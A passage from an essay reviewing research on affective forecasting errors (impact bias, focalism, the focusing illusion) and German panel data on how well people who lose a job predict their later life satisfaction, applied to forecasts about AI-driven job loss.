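Wilson and colleagues followed 263 fans through five weeks of the 1997 season to find out how they actually felt. Their happiness on Monday or Tuesday was no higher after a Saturday win than after a loss. When asked what they had been thinking about that day, fans mentioned the game in 3 of 283 answers.

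Only the third study compared the same people's predictions and feelings, and it had just 27 participants. Fans without the diary expected to be 1.4 points happier than usual, on a nine-point scale, the day after a win, but were 0.1 points less happy than usual. Fans with the diary expected to be 0.1 points happier and were 0.5 points less happy. The error was about 1.6 points without the diary and 0.6 with it. This difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), although a test of the specific pattern the researchers had predicted gave a clearer result. So there is good evidence that listing other activities makes forecasts more moderate, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

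People can also overestimate how much joy an event will bring, as the fans did. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar result from the 1996 presidential election, when Democrats overestimated how happy Bill Clinton's victory would make them. Unlike immune neglect, focalism can explain why people overestimate joy.

### Two questions that sound alike

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be in general. Later, the researchers ask them how happy they are, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that people misunderstand the first question (*Accuracy and Artifact*, 2012). Someone who has just imagined their candidate losing may take "In general, how happy will you feel?" to mean "How happy will you feel about the defeat?"

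That would be different from focalism, in which people understand that the question is about their life in general but expect the event to dominate it. Levine and colleagues were describing people who answer a different question well.

The researchers tested the idea with the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, imagined that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted their happiness in general and half predicted their happiness about the result. One to three days after Obama's victory, the researchers asked half of each group how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result. The analysis covers the 394 students who clearly preferred Obama or his opponent, John McCain.

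The wording of the question made almost no difference to people's predictions but a large difference to what they reported afterwards. On a nine-point scale, McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 for happiness in general and 3.06 for happiness about the result. Afterwards, they were far happier in general than they had predicted, while Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted. When asked about the result, McCain's supporters felt just as bad as they had predicted and Obama's felt slightly better. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general one.

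In a follow-up, 200 other students answered one of the two forecasting questions and then explained how they had understood it. At least three-quarters of those who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

Levine and colleagues found that clearer wording removed about two-thirds of the overestimate among students awaiting an exam grade. Most did worse than they had hoped. Those asked only the usual general question had predicted a happiness of 4.4 out of 9 if this happened, but reported 6.4. Others were first asked how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. They had predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0.

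Finally, Levine and colleagues combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They expressed each overestimate as an effect size, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{predicted intensity} - \text{reported intensity}}{\text{standard deviation of the answers}}.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average effect size depended on how and when researchers asked people about their actual feelings.

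| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed reliably from zero. It came from the usual procedure, which Gilbert and colleagues had used for every result in the first table.

This research tests how strongly people feel at a given moment, not how long the feeling lasts, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. When a study had measured feelings several times, they used only the measurement closest to the event, so their averages leave out the later measurements that would be most informative about AI.

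Their criticism still applies to polls about AI. When pollsters ask how AI will affect mental wellbeing by 2035, some respondents may be predicting how they will feel when they think about AI. Even if that prediction is right, it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of how satisfied people will be with their lives.

### Is the impact bias alive or dead?

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their conclusion, used a faulty classification and miscoded some of the studies they included. They also objected to averaging across experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Some experiments, such as the football diary, had deliberately reduced the bias, so including them would make people look more accurate than they usually are.

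Wilson and Gilbert also objected that Levine and colleagues had counted a wait of two minutes, or a couple of unrelated questions, as a delay. They thought this absurd, because people would obviously still be thinking about the event.

Levine, Lench and colleagues responded with an experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They gave 94 people a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and asked how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. The average prediction was 4.9 out of 9. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not reliably different from the prediction. Those who first answered questions about how well written the article was and whether it had kept their attention averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

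Two minutes can be enough to make an accurate forecast look exaggerated. This supports how Levine and colleagues classified the studies. It also illustrates how fast a feeling can fade once attention moves on, which is much of what Wilson and Gilbert had argued since the football experiments.

The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether people overestimate how strongly they will feel about an event. With Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the effect size rises from −0.01 to 0.50 for questions asked immediately, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for those asked after a delay. Each of these averages comes from only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change the conclusion. The 2008 election experiment is better evidence, because Levine and colleagues assigned the questions at random and everyone was reacting to the same event. It supports their view that people can predict the strength of these feelings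 well, at least when they understand the event and it is only a few days away.

There is much less disagreement about duration. Levine and colleagues suggest that the impact bias may come largely from errors in predicting how often and how long people will feel something, rather than how intensely.

They also argue that intensity matters in its own right. Years after losing a child, parents may be in much the same general mood as before and feel extreme distress only when they think about the death, but nobody would conclude that they had been wrong to fear it. Similarly, if displaced workers' average mood recovered, a forecast of constant misery would have been wrong, but the workers might still have lost something they had good reason to value.

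### Intensity, frequency and mood

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked separately how intensely people would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how the event would affect their overall mood. Earlier studies had mixed these questions together.

In the first study, 643 students predicted how they would feel about an exam grade and reported their feelings two days after receiving it. With the traditional general question, they overestimated by 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. They overestimated the frequency of their feelings by 1.2 points, the effect on their mood by 0.6 and the intensity by 0.4. The low figure for mood may be unreliable, because students had to judge how much the grade was affecting their mood, and people don't always know why they are in a good or bad one.

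The second study measured mood more directly, as the share of a day that people spent feeling happy, angry or scared. Three weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, people predicted how they would feel if Donald Trump won, both in the week of the vote and three weeks later. The analysis covers 706 people who saw one candidate's victory as good and the other's as bad. About three-quarters of them saw Trump's victory as the bad outcome.

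Participants predicted the intensity of their feelings about the election result almost perfectly, but overestimated the share of the day they would spend having those feelings by about 14 percentage points. They also overestimated how much of the day they would spend in the mood they had predicted, and this error grew from about 8 percentage points in the week of the election to about 18 points three weeks later.

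This is direct evidence of durability bias. People's moods recovered faster than they had foreseen, while their feelings about Trump's victory stayed about as strong as they had predicted. If they had only misjudged the initial shock, the error should have stayed the same or shrunk as the shock wore off. But the study followed them for only three weeks, and a forecast about AI may look ahead twenty years.

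Lench and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments to find the causes of these errors. People got the frequency wrong because they misjudged how often they would think about the event, which is focalism again, and the intensity wrong because the event came to seem more or less important. For example, someone who now thinks of their job as their whole identity may misjudge how intensely they will mind losing it if work later becomes less important to them.

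### Ten years after September 11

*Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, by Doré, Meksin and colleagues, examines whether people can predict their feelings about an event years in advance. It uses surveys of American adults from 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each survey, people rated their sadness, fear and anger about the attacks from 1 to 5. In the first three, they also predicted their ratings for around the time of the next survey, which was one, two or seven years later.

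On average, the forecasts were almost exactly right. People slightly underestimated their negative feelings after one year (by 0.13 points), were accurate after two, and slightly overestimated them after seven (by 0.16). They also correctly predicted that their anger would outlast their fear. People who predicted stronger feelings than others tended to have stronger feelings, including after seven years.

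Only 202 people completed all four surveys, about a tenth of those who had answered the first, and people who still cared about the attacks may have been more willing to fill in a 17-page questionnaire about them. Participants also had an advantage over most forecasters, because they made even their first forecasts after the attacks, when they already knew how the news had felt. A similar study of AI would ask people who had just lost their jobs, rather than people worried about losing them.

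Another study of the attacks shows why these forecasts can't be read as predictions of wellbeing. Levine and colleagues describe people who recorded their emotions in electronic diaries a few months before September 11 and again a few months after. Their everyday emotions were the same in both periods, but when researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Doré and colleagues' participants could predict their feelings about the attacks years ahead, but the researchers didn't ask them to predict their everyday emotions.

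### From a football game to a lost occupation

The error is best established for general mood in the days and weeks after a single bad event. Researchers who set out to criticise the early experiments found it again in much larger samples, and clearer questions reduced it but did not remove it. The evidence is more mixed for good events. The tenure study is the only one here that compares predicted and reported general happiness beyond a few months. It included only seven people who had recently been refused tenure, and its forecasts for the second five years after the decision were accurate.

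Most of the participants were also students, who have less experience of loss than middle-aged workers, so their forecasts could be worse than average. But they knew what elections and exams involve, whereas nobody has yet lived in an economy where AI does most of the work. A panel study of real job losses, discussed below, addresses some of these problems by following working adults for years.

The larger difference is how much the events change everyday life. An election result or a bad grade leaves most people with the same classes, meals and friends as before, and these take their minds off it. The football diary worked because the fans only had to think about their usual week, which the game would hardly change.

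Losing an occupation changes how a person spends the week. If Ana, the translator in the earlier example, filled in the diary before losing her job, she could still list meals and time with friends, but she would have to guess what would fill the eight hours a day she now spends translating. Leaving those hours blank would make her forecast too gloomy if she later found something she liked doing, but not if they stayed empty.

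## Do scenarios about AI make people neglect the rest of life?

Scenarios about AI probably do make people neglect the rest of life, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. A typical scenario describes one change, such as machines taking over most jobs, and leaves out everything that would stay the same. Readers then focus on that change when they judge how people would feel, but people living through it will also be thinking about other things, such as their health and families.

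In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman call this kind of error the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole life while thinking about one part of it, they give that part too much weight. Focalism is the same error in a forecast, but the focusing illusion also affects how people judge their lives today. In one experiment, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first.

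### Californian weather and other people's bad moods

Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own lives from −5 to +5. Others estimated how a student with their own values and interests would rate life at one of the other universities.

Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied with their lives. But Midwesterners expected a student in California to be 0.57 points more satisfied than one in the Midwest, and Californians expected a difference of 0.64. Both groups knew that Californians would like their climate much more, and the Californians guessed the size of that gap almost exactly (2.45 points, against an actual 2.35). Yet both groups overestimated how much such circumstances affect satisfaction with life as a whole.

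Students also rated the climate as slightly more important when they thought about someone in the other region than about someone in their own, which suggests that the contrast between the regions drew their attention to the weather. Telling half the students that the survey was about climate had no such effect. A pollster therefore can't assume that a questionnaire with "AI" in its title distorts every answer, but a question that contrasts life with and without AI might.

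Schkade and Kahneman concede in a footnote that the illusion is less severe when people focus on something that is important. Their students rated job prospects among the most important parts of life and climate well below them. *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* is a better guide to AI. In that paper, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) asked working women what share of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood. The women also estimated the share for people in various circumstances, and about 85 women made each estimate.

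| People compared | Estimated time in a bad mood | Reported time in a bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 / over $100,000 | 58% / 26% | 32% / 20% |
| Women over 40: alone / married | 41% / 28% | 21% / 23% |
| Close supervision at work / none | 64% / 22% | 37% / 19% |
| No health insurance / excellent benefits | 50% / 19% | 27% / 22% |

The poorer women did have more bad moods than the richer ones, but the estimated gap was about two and a half times too large. Nearly all of the error was in the estimates for the less fortunate group in each pair. People may overestimate bad moods in general, which would cancel out the illusion for the fortunate and add to it for the less fortunate. If so, scenarios of joblessness should mislead readers more than scenarios of wealth.

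Both studies compare different people at one time, while a forecast about AI concerns a change. Schkade and Kahneman describe an experiment by Loewenstein and Frederick that is closer to such a forecast. One group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their wellbeing over the next decade, and another group judged how similar changes had affected them over the past decade. The first group expected much larger effects than the second group reported. But the second group was relying on memory and may have underestimated effects that were real at the time.

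### More likely, or more miserable?

Scenarios can also cause a separate error by changing how likely an event seems. When people see a list of possible reasons a car won't start, they assign too much probability to the listed causes and too little to "other causes". Listing the members of a category also makes the whole category seem more probable. Someone who reads about AI replacing call-centre staff, then accountants, then radiologists may think mass unemployment is more likely than someone who reads only the words "mass unemployment" would.

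A detailed story is usually less likely than a vague one, because more things have to happen for it to come true. If mass unemployment has a 50% chance, and governments would then have a 40% chance of failing to support people's incomes, a story that includes both has a 20% chance.

Suppose Ana, the translator, thinks she has a 10% chance of losing her job to AI and that the loss would lower her life satisfaction by 1 point. After reading a vivid scenario, she raises these figures to 20% and 2 points. Her expected loss is now four times as large:

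$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.1 \quad\text{before,}\qquad 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4 \quad\text{after.}$$

Only the change from 1 point to 2 is about feelings. To measure it, researchers have to tell survey respondents to assume that the event has happened.

### Rewriting a survey question

In May, Rainie and Anderson asked Americans whether AI would undermine people's sense of purpose or help them find more of it, and respondents split 64 to 36. Neither option mentions any source of purpose other than tasks, so this question would be a good one to rewrite.

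The question asks only about direction, so people who exaggerate a loss give the same answer as people who don't. To detect focalism, a pollster has to ask about size. Five steps would turn it into such a question for people with jobs:

1. Ask people to assume the event, and fix their income. This keeps beliefs about likelihood and money out of the answer.
2. Name a date well after the event, so that people don't judge years without a job by the shock of losing it.
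3. Ask about an ordinary day.
4. Mention family, health and friends.
5. Ask for a number from 0 to 10, once for life without the job and once for life with it.

The result might read:

> Suppose you lost your job to AI in 2031 and have not had paid work since. Your household income is the same as it would have been. It is now an ordinary Tuesday in 2036. Go through the day from waking up to going to bed, and write down what you are doing and who is with you. Think about your family, your health, your friends and whatever else is on your mind. How worthwhile do the things you do in your life feel, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely)? Now suppose you still had your job in 2036. Go through an ordinary Tuesday in the same way. What number would you give?

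Comparing this with the original question would not isolate focalism, because too much else has changed. The pollster should instead give a random half of respondents a short version, with the same job loss, income, date and scale but without the instructions to go through the day and think about family, health and friends. For each person, the predicted effect is

$$F = (\text{rating without the job}) - (\text{rating with the job}).$$

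If the ratings in the short version were 4 without the job and 7 with it, the predicted effect would be −3. If the ratings in the long version were 5.5 and 7, the predicted effect would be −1.5, and the 1.5-point difference between the versions would be a sign of focalism.

That difference might also arise because thinking through a free Tuesday reminds people that they would enjoy having more time. In that case, forecasts would become more cheerful overall, whereas focalism predicts that the diary group would make fewer forecasts of both large losses and large gains. A third group could spend the same amount of time describing which tasks AI would be doing in 2036. If their forecasts were as moderate as the diary group's, the extra thought would explain the moderation, whatever its subject.

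The survey could also ask what percentage of that Tuesday people expect to spend in a bad mood. Kahneman and colleagues argue that questions about life as a whole remind people of their circumstances, while most of the day passes without such reminders. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, having a job correlated 0.14 with life satisfaction but only 0.01 with happiness during the day. The women without jobs weren't necessarily looking for work, so this is weak evidence about layoffs, but it is a good reason to ask both questions.

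This proposed test would show only whether attention changes the forecasts. As with the football fans, more moderate forecasts might not be more accurate. Checking accuracy would mean asking the same people again after some had lost their jobs, and by then they might use the scale differently. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises this problem for patients' ratings of their quality of life. A person who has learned how bad life can get may give a 6 to a life they would once have called a 5. According to *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of research on illness and disability, patients misreport how they feel and healthy people also mispredict it. To detect a change in how people use the scale, researchers could have them rate the same short description of a stranger's life before and after the job loss.

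### The rest of life changes too

The long version depends on people being able to predict how they would spend their Tuesday. They have to guess what would fill their working hours, and they may also be wrong about how much they would see their friends.

*Jobless, Friendless, and Broke* (Powdthavee, 2009) uses a survey that followed British households for years and asked people to rate their satisfaction with parts of their lives from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with social life was 0.19 points lower in the second year of unemployment and 0.32 points lower in the third. Satisfaction with finances fell by 0.66 points in the first year, even after Powdthavee adjusted for income, which suggests that people were worrying about money they might need later. Unemployed people were more satisfied with their amount of leisure time, but this was only weakly linked to their satisfaction with life overall,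 while the link for social life was more than three times as strong.

So the diary would correct for neglecting the rest of life but encourage respondents to assume that the rest of life stays the same. A respondent who fills the imaginary Tuesday with lunches and visits may be making this new mistake. *Unemployment: Where does it Hurt?* attributes 85% to 93% of the loss of wellbeing from unemployment to something other than lost money. Keeping household income the same in the question therefore leaves most of the harm in place, and respondents have to imagine that harm without help.

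The wording also determines which part of the loss people notice. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Just over a quarter of workers were motivated mainly by money, and the rest mostly by the work itself, the company or the status. Yet a majority said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary. A fifth said they would stay even if guaranteed up to 120% of it.

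Perhaps these people would gladly quit and find purpose elsewhere. But an offer of free money draws attention to money and free time, just as a question about purpose draws attention to what work provides besides pay. Focalism could make forecasts too cheerful in the first case and too gloomy in the second. The two situations also differ in that people choose to quit a job but don't choose to be replaced by a machine.

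### Will people stop thinking about AI?

The focusing illusion depends on people's attention moving on, and whether it does after a job loss seems to vary a great deal. In *Thinking About It*, Dolan and Powdthavee (2008) used the same British survey's open question about important events in the past year. Of 2,973 unemployed respondents, only 340 mentioned losing a job or the risk of losing one. Many of the others mentioned something else, such as a holiday or a wedding, and about 690 said that nothing important had happened. But some of them must have lost their jobs more than a year earlier, so not mentioning the loss doesn't prove that they had stopped thinking about it.

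On a four-point happiness scale, unemployment lowered the ratings of people who didn't mention it by 0.07 points. Those who did mention it were 0.24 points less happy than employed people with no such worries. Dolan and Powdthavee point out that the cause could run the other way, since unhappy people may dwell more on being unemployed. People also rated their happiness compared with "usual", which could hide a loss that had lasted for years.

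Employed people who mentioned the risk of losing their job were about as unhappy as unemployed people who didn't mention unemployment. The threat of being replaced by AI may remain in the news for years, so a forecast that covers only people who lose their jobs would leave out those who worry throughout that time but stay employed.

AI may also be harder to ignore than a past layoff. In the May poll, 18% of Americans said it already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. But students in Michigan live with the winter every day too, and it doesn't make them less satisfied with their lives. Novelty probably matters more than exposure. People lose interest in an event once they have explained it, as Wilson and Gilbert illustrate with a student who gets an unexpected A. If AI keeps acquiring new abilities, workers may have to explain it to themselves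 again every few months, and they could be slow to adapt.

On the other hand, joblessness could become normal. Powdthavee cites several studies in which unemployed people suffer less socially where more people are unemployed. Someone who reads a scenario today probably pictures a jobless person surrounded by people with careers. If half the neighbours were also out of work, that person would feel less shame and have more company, so the reader's forecast would be too gloomy.

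Schkade and Kahneman began their research by asking whether people could predict how a warmer climate would affect future generations, and they suspected that people would exaggerate the harm. But they compared two regions at one time, so their study can't show how people respond when everyone's circumstances change together. It does show that sharing a hardship doesn't remove it, since Midwesterners still disliked their winters even though all their neighbours had the same weather.

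### Harms that a scenario leaves out

Focalism can also make people underestimate harm, because they give too little weight to whatever a scenario omits. Before the dormitory lottery, students based their predictions largely on the buildings, which differed a lot, and neglected social life, which differed less. Yet when researchers asked them directly, the students said social life mattered more, according to Coleman. Readers who compare a future of AI wealth with one of AI unemployment may likewise notice the difference in income and overlook any loneliness that both futures share.

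Slow harms are especially easy to miss. Coleman argues that people judge how bad a condition is by its initial intensity and so underrate chronic conditions such as pain and depression. In one study, people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although the reverse is more likely. Dolan writes in *attention seekers* that people hardly adapt to losing their sense of smell, and suspects that most of us would expect to adapt. Wilson and Gilbert add that distress over minor troubles can outlast distress over serious ones, because minor troubles give people less reason to start coping.

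Work that gradually becomes less meaningful could be a harm of this kind. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks with and without AI. Copying and pasting the AI's answers reduced their sense that the work was meaningful by about 10% and their sense of owning it by nearly 20%. Using AI to develop their own ideas reduced neither. The tasks were brief, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling would fade or build up over years of such work.

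Even a small effect on each person could matter if it lasted, because it would affect so many people. Suppose 5% of adults lose their jobs to AI and each loses 1 point of life satisfaction, while another 60% keep their jobs and each lose 0.1 points because the work has become duller. The job losses would lower the national average by 0.05 points, and the duller work would lower it by 0.06. A scenario about mass layoffs would draw attention only to the people who lost their jobs, so readers could exaggerate how badly those people would feel and still underestimate the total harm.

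## Do people who lose a job foresee how they will feel five years later?

People who have just lost a job expect to recover partly, but on average they recover more than they expect. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, found that newly unemployed Germans failed to foresee about a third of the improvement in their life satisfaction over the next five years. But life satisfaction did not improve for the few who stayed unemployed for all five years, and their forecasts were, if anything, too hopeful. The average error may therefore have more to do with finding work again than with adapting to unemployment.

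### Two questions, five years apart

The German Socio-Economic Panel surveys the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, respondents answered "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" and then "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" Both answers were on a scale from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied), so for anyone still in the survey five years later, we can compare the forecast with the satisfaction they then reported.

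Neither question mentions an event, which avoids the misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues found in earlier experiments. The German respondents had lost their jobs, and no one told them to think about the loss before forecasting.

Odermatt and Stutzer counted people as newly unemployed if they had registered as unemployed since their previous interview. They left out anyone aged 60 or over, or close to retirement, because those people might have been predicting how they would feel as pensioners. That gave them 3,226 observations from the first year after the job loss and 1,742 from five to six years after it. They kept people in the sample whether or not they found work, because dropping those who did would have left only the unluckiest and made the forecasts look very inaccurate.

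### Errors in uneventful years

People mispredict their life satisfaction even when nothing much happens to them, and their errors depend on their age. The simplest measure, each unemployed person's prediction minus what they later reported, would therefore include errors that have nothing to do with unemployment. *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing* (Schwandt, 2015) matched 132,609 forecasts from the same German survey to what the same people reported five years later. People in their twenties overestimated their future satisfaction by about 0.7 points. The error shrank from about age 30 and reversed at 55, and 68-year-olds underestimated theirs by 0.3 points.

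The pattern was similar for men and women and in East and West Germany, but slightly stronger among people with more education. Adjusting for events such as divorce and layoffs hardly changed it. Schwandt couldn't tell whether young people overestimate how much will go right or how much they will enjoy it when it does. Some of the apparent error could also come from people using the scale differently as they age, if they would rate the same life 8 at 35 but 7 at 40.

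So even before losing a job, a 25-year-old is likely to forecast too high and a 65-year-old too low. To remove these habitual errors, Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person with themselves. Their baseline was the period more than three years before the job loss, since life satisfaction often starts falling before the job ends. In the last year before unemployment, life satisfaction was already 0.22 points below the baseline. They also adjusted for age, calendar year, region and household income, among other things. Because they adjusted for income, their figures leave out some of the harm from having less money.

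Their results therefore show how much losing a job *changes* a person's forecasting error. For a young worker, the usual optimism could easily be larger than the pessimism that job loss adds. If the two errors add up, a 23-year-old who has just lost a job would be too optimistic by 0.7 points because of their age and too pessimistic by 0.2 because of the job loss, and would end up about half a point less satisfied than they predicted.

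### Calculating the unforeseen share

We need three numbers for each event, all measured against the baseline. $E_1$ is the event's effect on life satisfaction at the first interview afterwards, $E_5$ is its effect five years after that interview, and $F$ is its effect on the forecast people make at the first interview of their life satisfaction five years later. If people expected to be fully back to normal by then, $F$ would be zero.

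Odermatt and Stutzer treat the forecast as a mixture of how people feel now and how they will actually feel. The weight on the present is $\alpha$ (alpha):

$$F = (1-\alpha)E_5 + \alpha E_1.$$

Subtracting $E_5$ from both sides gives $F - E_5 = \alpha(E_1 - E_5)$, and so

$$\alpha = \frac{F - E_5}{E_1 - E_5}.$$

The numerator is the forecasting error, and the denominator is the change between the first interview and the later one, so alpha is the share of the change that people didn't foresee. It is 0 if they predict the change perfectly and 1 if they expect to feel the same in five years as they do now.

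For everyone who became unemployed, life satisfaction was 0.818 points below the baseline at first and 0.161 points below it five years later. The forecasts were 0.375 points below the baseline. So

$$\alpha = \frac{-0.375 - (-0.161)}{-0.818 - (-0.161)} = \frac{-0.214}{-0.657} \approx 0.33.$$

People regained about 0.66 points of satisfaction. They had predicted 0.44 of this and underestimated their recovery by 0.21. Between two and three years after losing their job, they were already more satisfied than they had predicted they would be after five.

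An error of 0.21 on an eleven-point scale is small. In the experiments described earlier, students were often off by one or two points on a shorter scale. The German forecasters had two advantages over most of those students. They already knew how the event had felt, and nobody had drawn their attention to it.

### Plant closures and other events

People who are becoming gloomier for some other reason may be more likely to lose their jobs, perhaps because they work less well. Their pessimism would then come before the unemployment and help to cause it. To rule this out, Odermatt and Stutzer repeated the analysis for 358 people who became unemployed because their workplace had closed, which had nothing to do with their mood. The error was more than twice as large:

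$$\alpha = \frac{-0.630 - (-0.136)}{-1.083 - (-0.136)} = \frac{-0.494}{-0.947} \approx 0.52.$$

Plant closures are probably the best match for a company that replaces a whole department with AI. But only 210 of the people who lost jobs in closures stayed in the survey for at least five years, and the margin of error is wide enough that their true alpha could be the same as for unemployment in general. They may also have recovered less fully than the five-year figure suggests, because their life satisfaction six or more years after the closure was 0.28 points below the baseline.

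The table compares job loss with the other events in the study. A negative error means that people were too pessimistic.

| Event | First-year effect | Predicted effect | Effect five years later | Error | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 | 0.33 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.083 | −0.630 | −0.136 | −0.494 | 0.52 |
| Death of a spouse | −1.241 | −0.617 | 0.017 | −0.634 | 0.50 |
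| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 | 0.56 |
| Marriage | 0.345 | 0.202 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.48 |
| Separation | −0.598 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 0.046 | – |
| Divorce | −0.266 | 0.104 | −0.035 | 0.139 | – |

Widowed people made the largest error. They expected to be 0.6 points less satisfied after five years than they had once been, but by then they were back at their old level. The errors for disability and marriage are less certain, because both are only just significant at the 10% level, the loosest conventional standard. The error for marriage also falls to about a third of its size if the analysis includes only people who gave both a forecast and an outcome.

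Newly-weds were too optimistic, but by much less than widowed people were too pessimistic, mainly because marriage had changed their satisfaction less in the first place. The alphas are almost the same. So although the errors resemble the laboratory pattern, in which people exaggerated bad events more than good ones, these results don't support the idea that people are especially likely to overlook recovery from bad events.

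People who had separated from a spouse were 0.6 points below their baseline and correctly predicted that they would be back at it five years later. People who feel bad can therefore still foresee feeling better, at least when the kind of recovery is familiar.

Five to six years after people lost their jobs, their current satisfaction had mostly recovered, but their forecasts for the following five years were still 0.37 points below the baseline, almost the same gap as in the first year. Losing a job seems to have lowered their expectations for longer than it lowered their satisfaction. The study follows too few of them for long enough to show whether this later pessimism was justified.

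### The people who stayed unemployed

Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose situation had not changed after at least five years, to try to separate adaptation from recovery caused by changed circumstances.

Unforeseen adaptation seems to explain much of the error in people's forecasts after widowhood and disability. A widow who still has no partner five years later can't have been too pessimistic about finding one. If she is more satisfied than she predicted, she probably failed to foresee how far she would adapt to living without her husband. People who remained widowed underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points, the same as widowed people in general. For people who remained disabled, the error was 0.32 points, larger than among all people who became disabled.

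The error disappeared for unemployment because people who were out of work for five years showed no adaptation that they could have overlooked. Their forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, but the group was small and the difference was not statistically significant. At the start of their unemployment, their satisfaction was about as low as that of everyone else who had lost a job.

This group's optimism is weak evidence about how well people predict feelings. Imagine 100 people who each correctly think they have a 90% chance of finding work within five years. The ten who don't find any will be less satisfied than they predicted, and anyone who studies only those ten will think they were naive. This group's satisfaction didn't recover while they were still unemployed, which is more informative. If that holds in larger samples, which the next section examines, most of the average recovery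 after a job loss comes from changed circumstances.

### Wrong about the job, or about life after it?

If most of the recovery came from new jobs, the newly unemployed may simply have underestimated their chances of getting one. Some invented figures show that this could explain the whole error. Suppose that being unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.8 points for as long as it lasts, and that people who have found work again are only 0.1 points below their baseline. Everyone knows this, but they think they have a 60% chance of having a job in five years, when in fact 90% of them will. The average forecast and the average outcome are then

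$$0.6 \times (-0.1) + 0.4 \times (-0.8) = -0.38,$$

$$0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times (-0.8) = -0.17.$$

In the example, the error is −0.21 and alpha is 0.33, as in the real data, even though nobody has misjudged how anything feels. A positive alpha therefore doesn't prove impact bias.

But a different set of beliefs would produce the same averages. People might know that 90% of them will find work, and expect to be 0.33 points below their baseline even then:

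$$0.9 \times (-0.33) + 0.1 \times (-0.8) \approx -0.38.$$

In this version, people who lose a job correctly judge their chances of finding another but misjudge what life will be like once they have it. They may expect the new job to be worse than it is, which is a mistake about circumstances, or they may expect losing the old one to hurt for longer than it does, which is durability bias.

Odermatt and Stutzer had no data on how likely respondents thought they were to find work, which researchers would need to choose between these explanations. More recent evidence counts against the first. Balleer, Duernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Biased expectations and labor market outcomes*, compared what Germans expected to happen to their jobs with what did happen. Unemployed people overestimated their chance of finding a job within two years by about 6 percentage points, or 11%. If the newly unemployed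 of the 1990s were equally hopeful about finding work, then expecting to stay unemployed can't explain why they were gloomy about life.

The two studies don't contradict each other, though. Balleer and colleagues looked at all unemployed people, including the long-term unemployed, and at two years rather than five. Someone can be too hopeful about finding work soon and too pessimistic about having work eventually. People may also not have thought about their job prospects when they answered the survey's second question. Someone who had just rated their life at 5 might have answered 6 out of general optimism.

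So some of the 0.21-point error may be impact bias, but nobody knows how much. Any such bias probably concerns how people feel once they are back at work. Neither explanation suggests that people adapt to unemployment itself more than they expect.

### Could the survey have created the error?

Odermatt and Stutzer checked several ways the survey might have produced misleading results. For example, people may come to use the scale differently and so only appear to have recovered. This would matter only if the change came between the forecast and the outcome, since both come after the job loss. Respondents had sometimes also rated how satisfied they had been a year earlier, and Odermatt and Stutzer compared these recollections with the ratings given at the time. They found no significant difference for unemployment or widowhood, which suggests that people's use of the scale hadn't changed,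 though faulty memory could have hidden a change.

A second worry is anchoring, in which people base one answer on a number they have just given. The survey always asked about the future right after the present, so people may have stayed too close to their first answer. Odermatt and Stutzer reply that anchoring should have produced similar errors after every event that changed people's satisfaction, but people made no such error after separation. So anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. It is also debatable whether anchoring would be a flaw in the survey, since people may also start from how they feel today and adjust too little when they think about their future outside the survey.

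The order of the survey questions doesn't seem to have affected people's forecasts. In five of the survey years, people reported changes in their family just before they rated their lives, while in other years at least one unrelated question came in between. Being reminded of a marriage or a bereavement made no significant difference to the forecasts. This test covers only family events, so it is indirect evidence about job loss.

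The presence of an interviewer doesn't explain the error either. A widower might not want to tell a stranger that he expects to be fine in five years. But respondents filled in about a third of the questionnaires without an interviewer, and the errors in those were just as large or larger.

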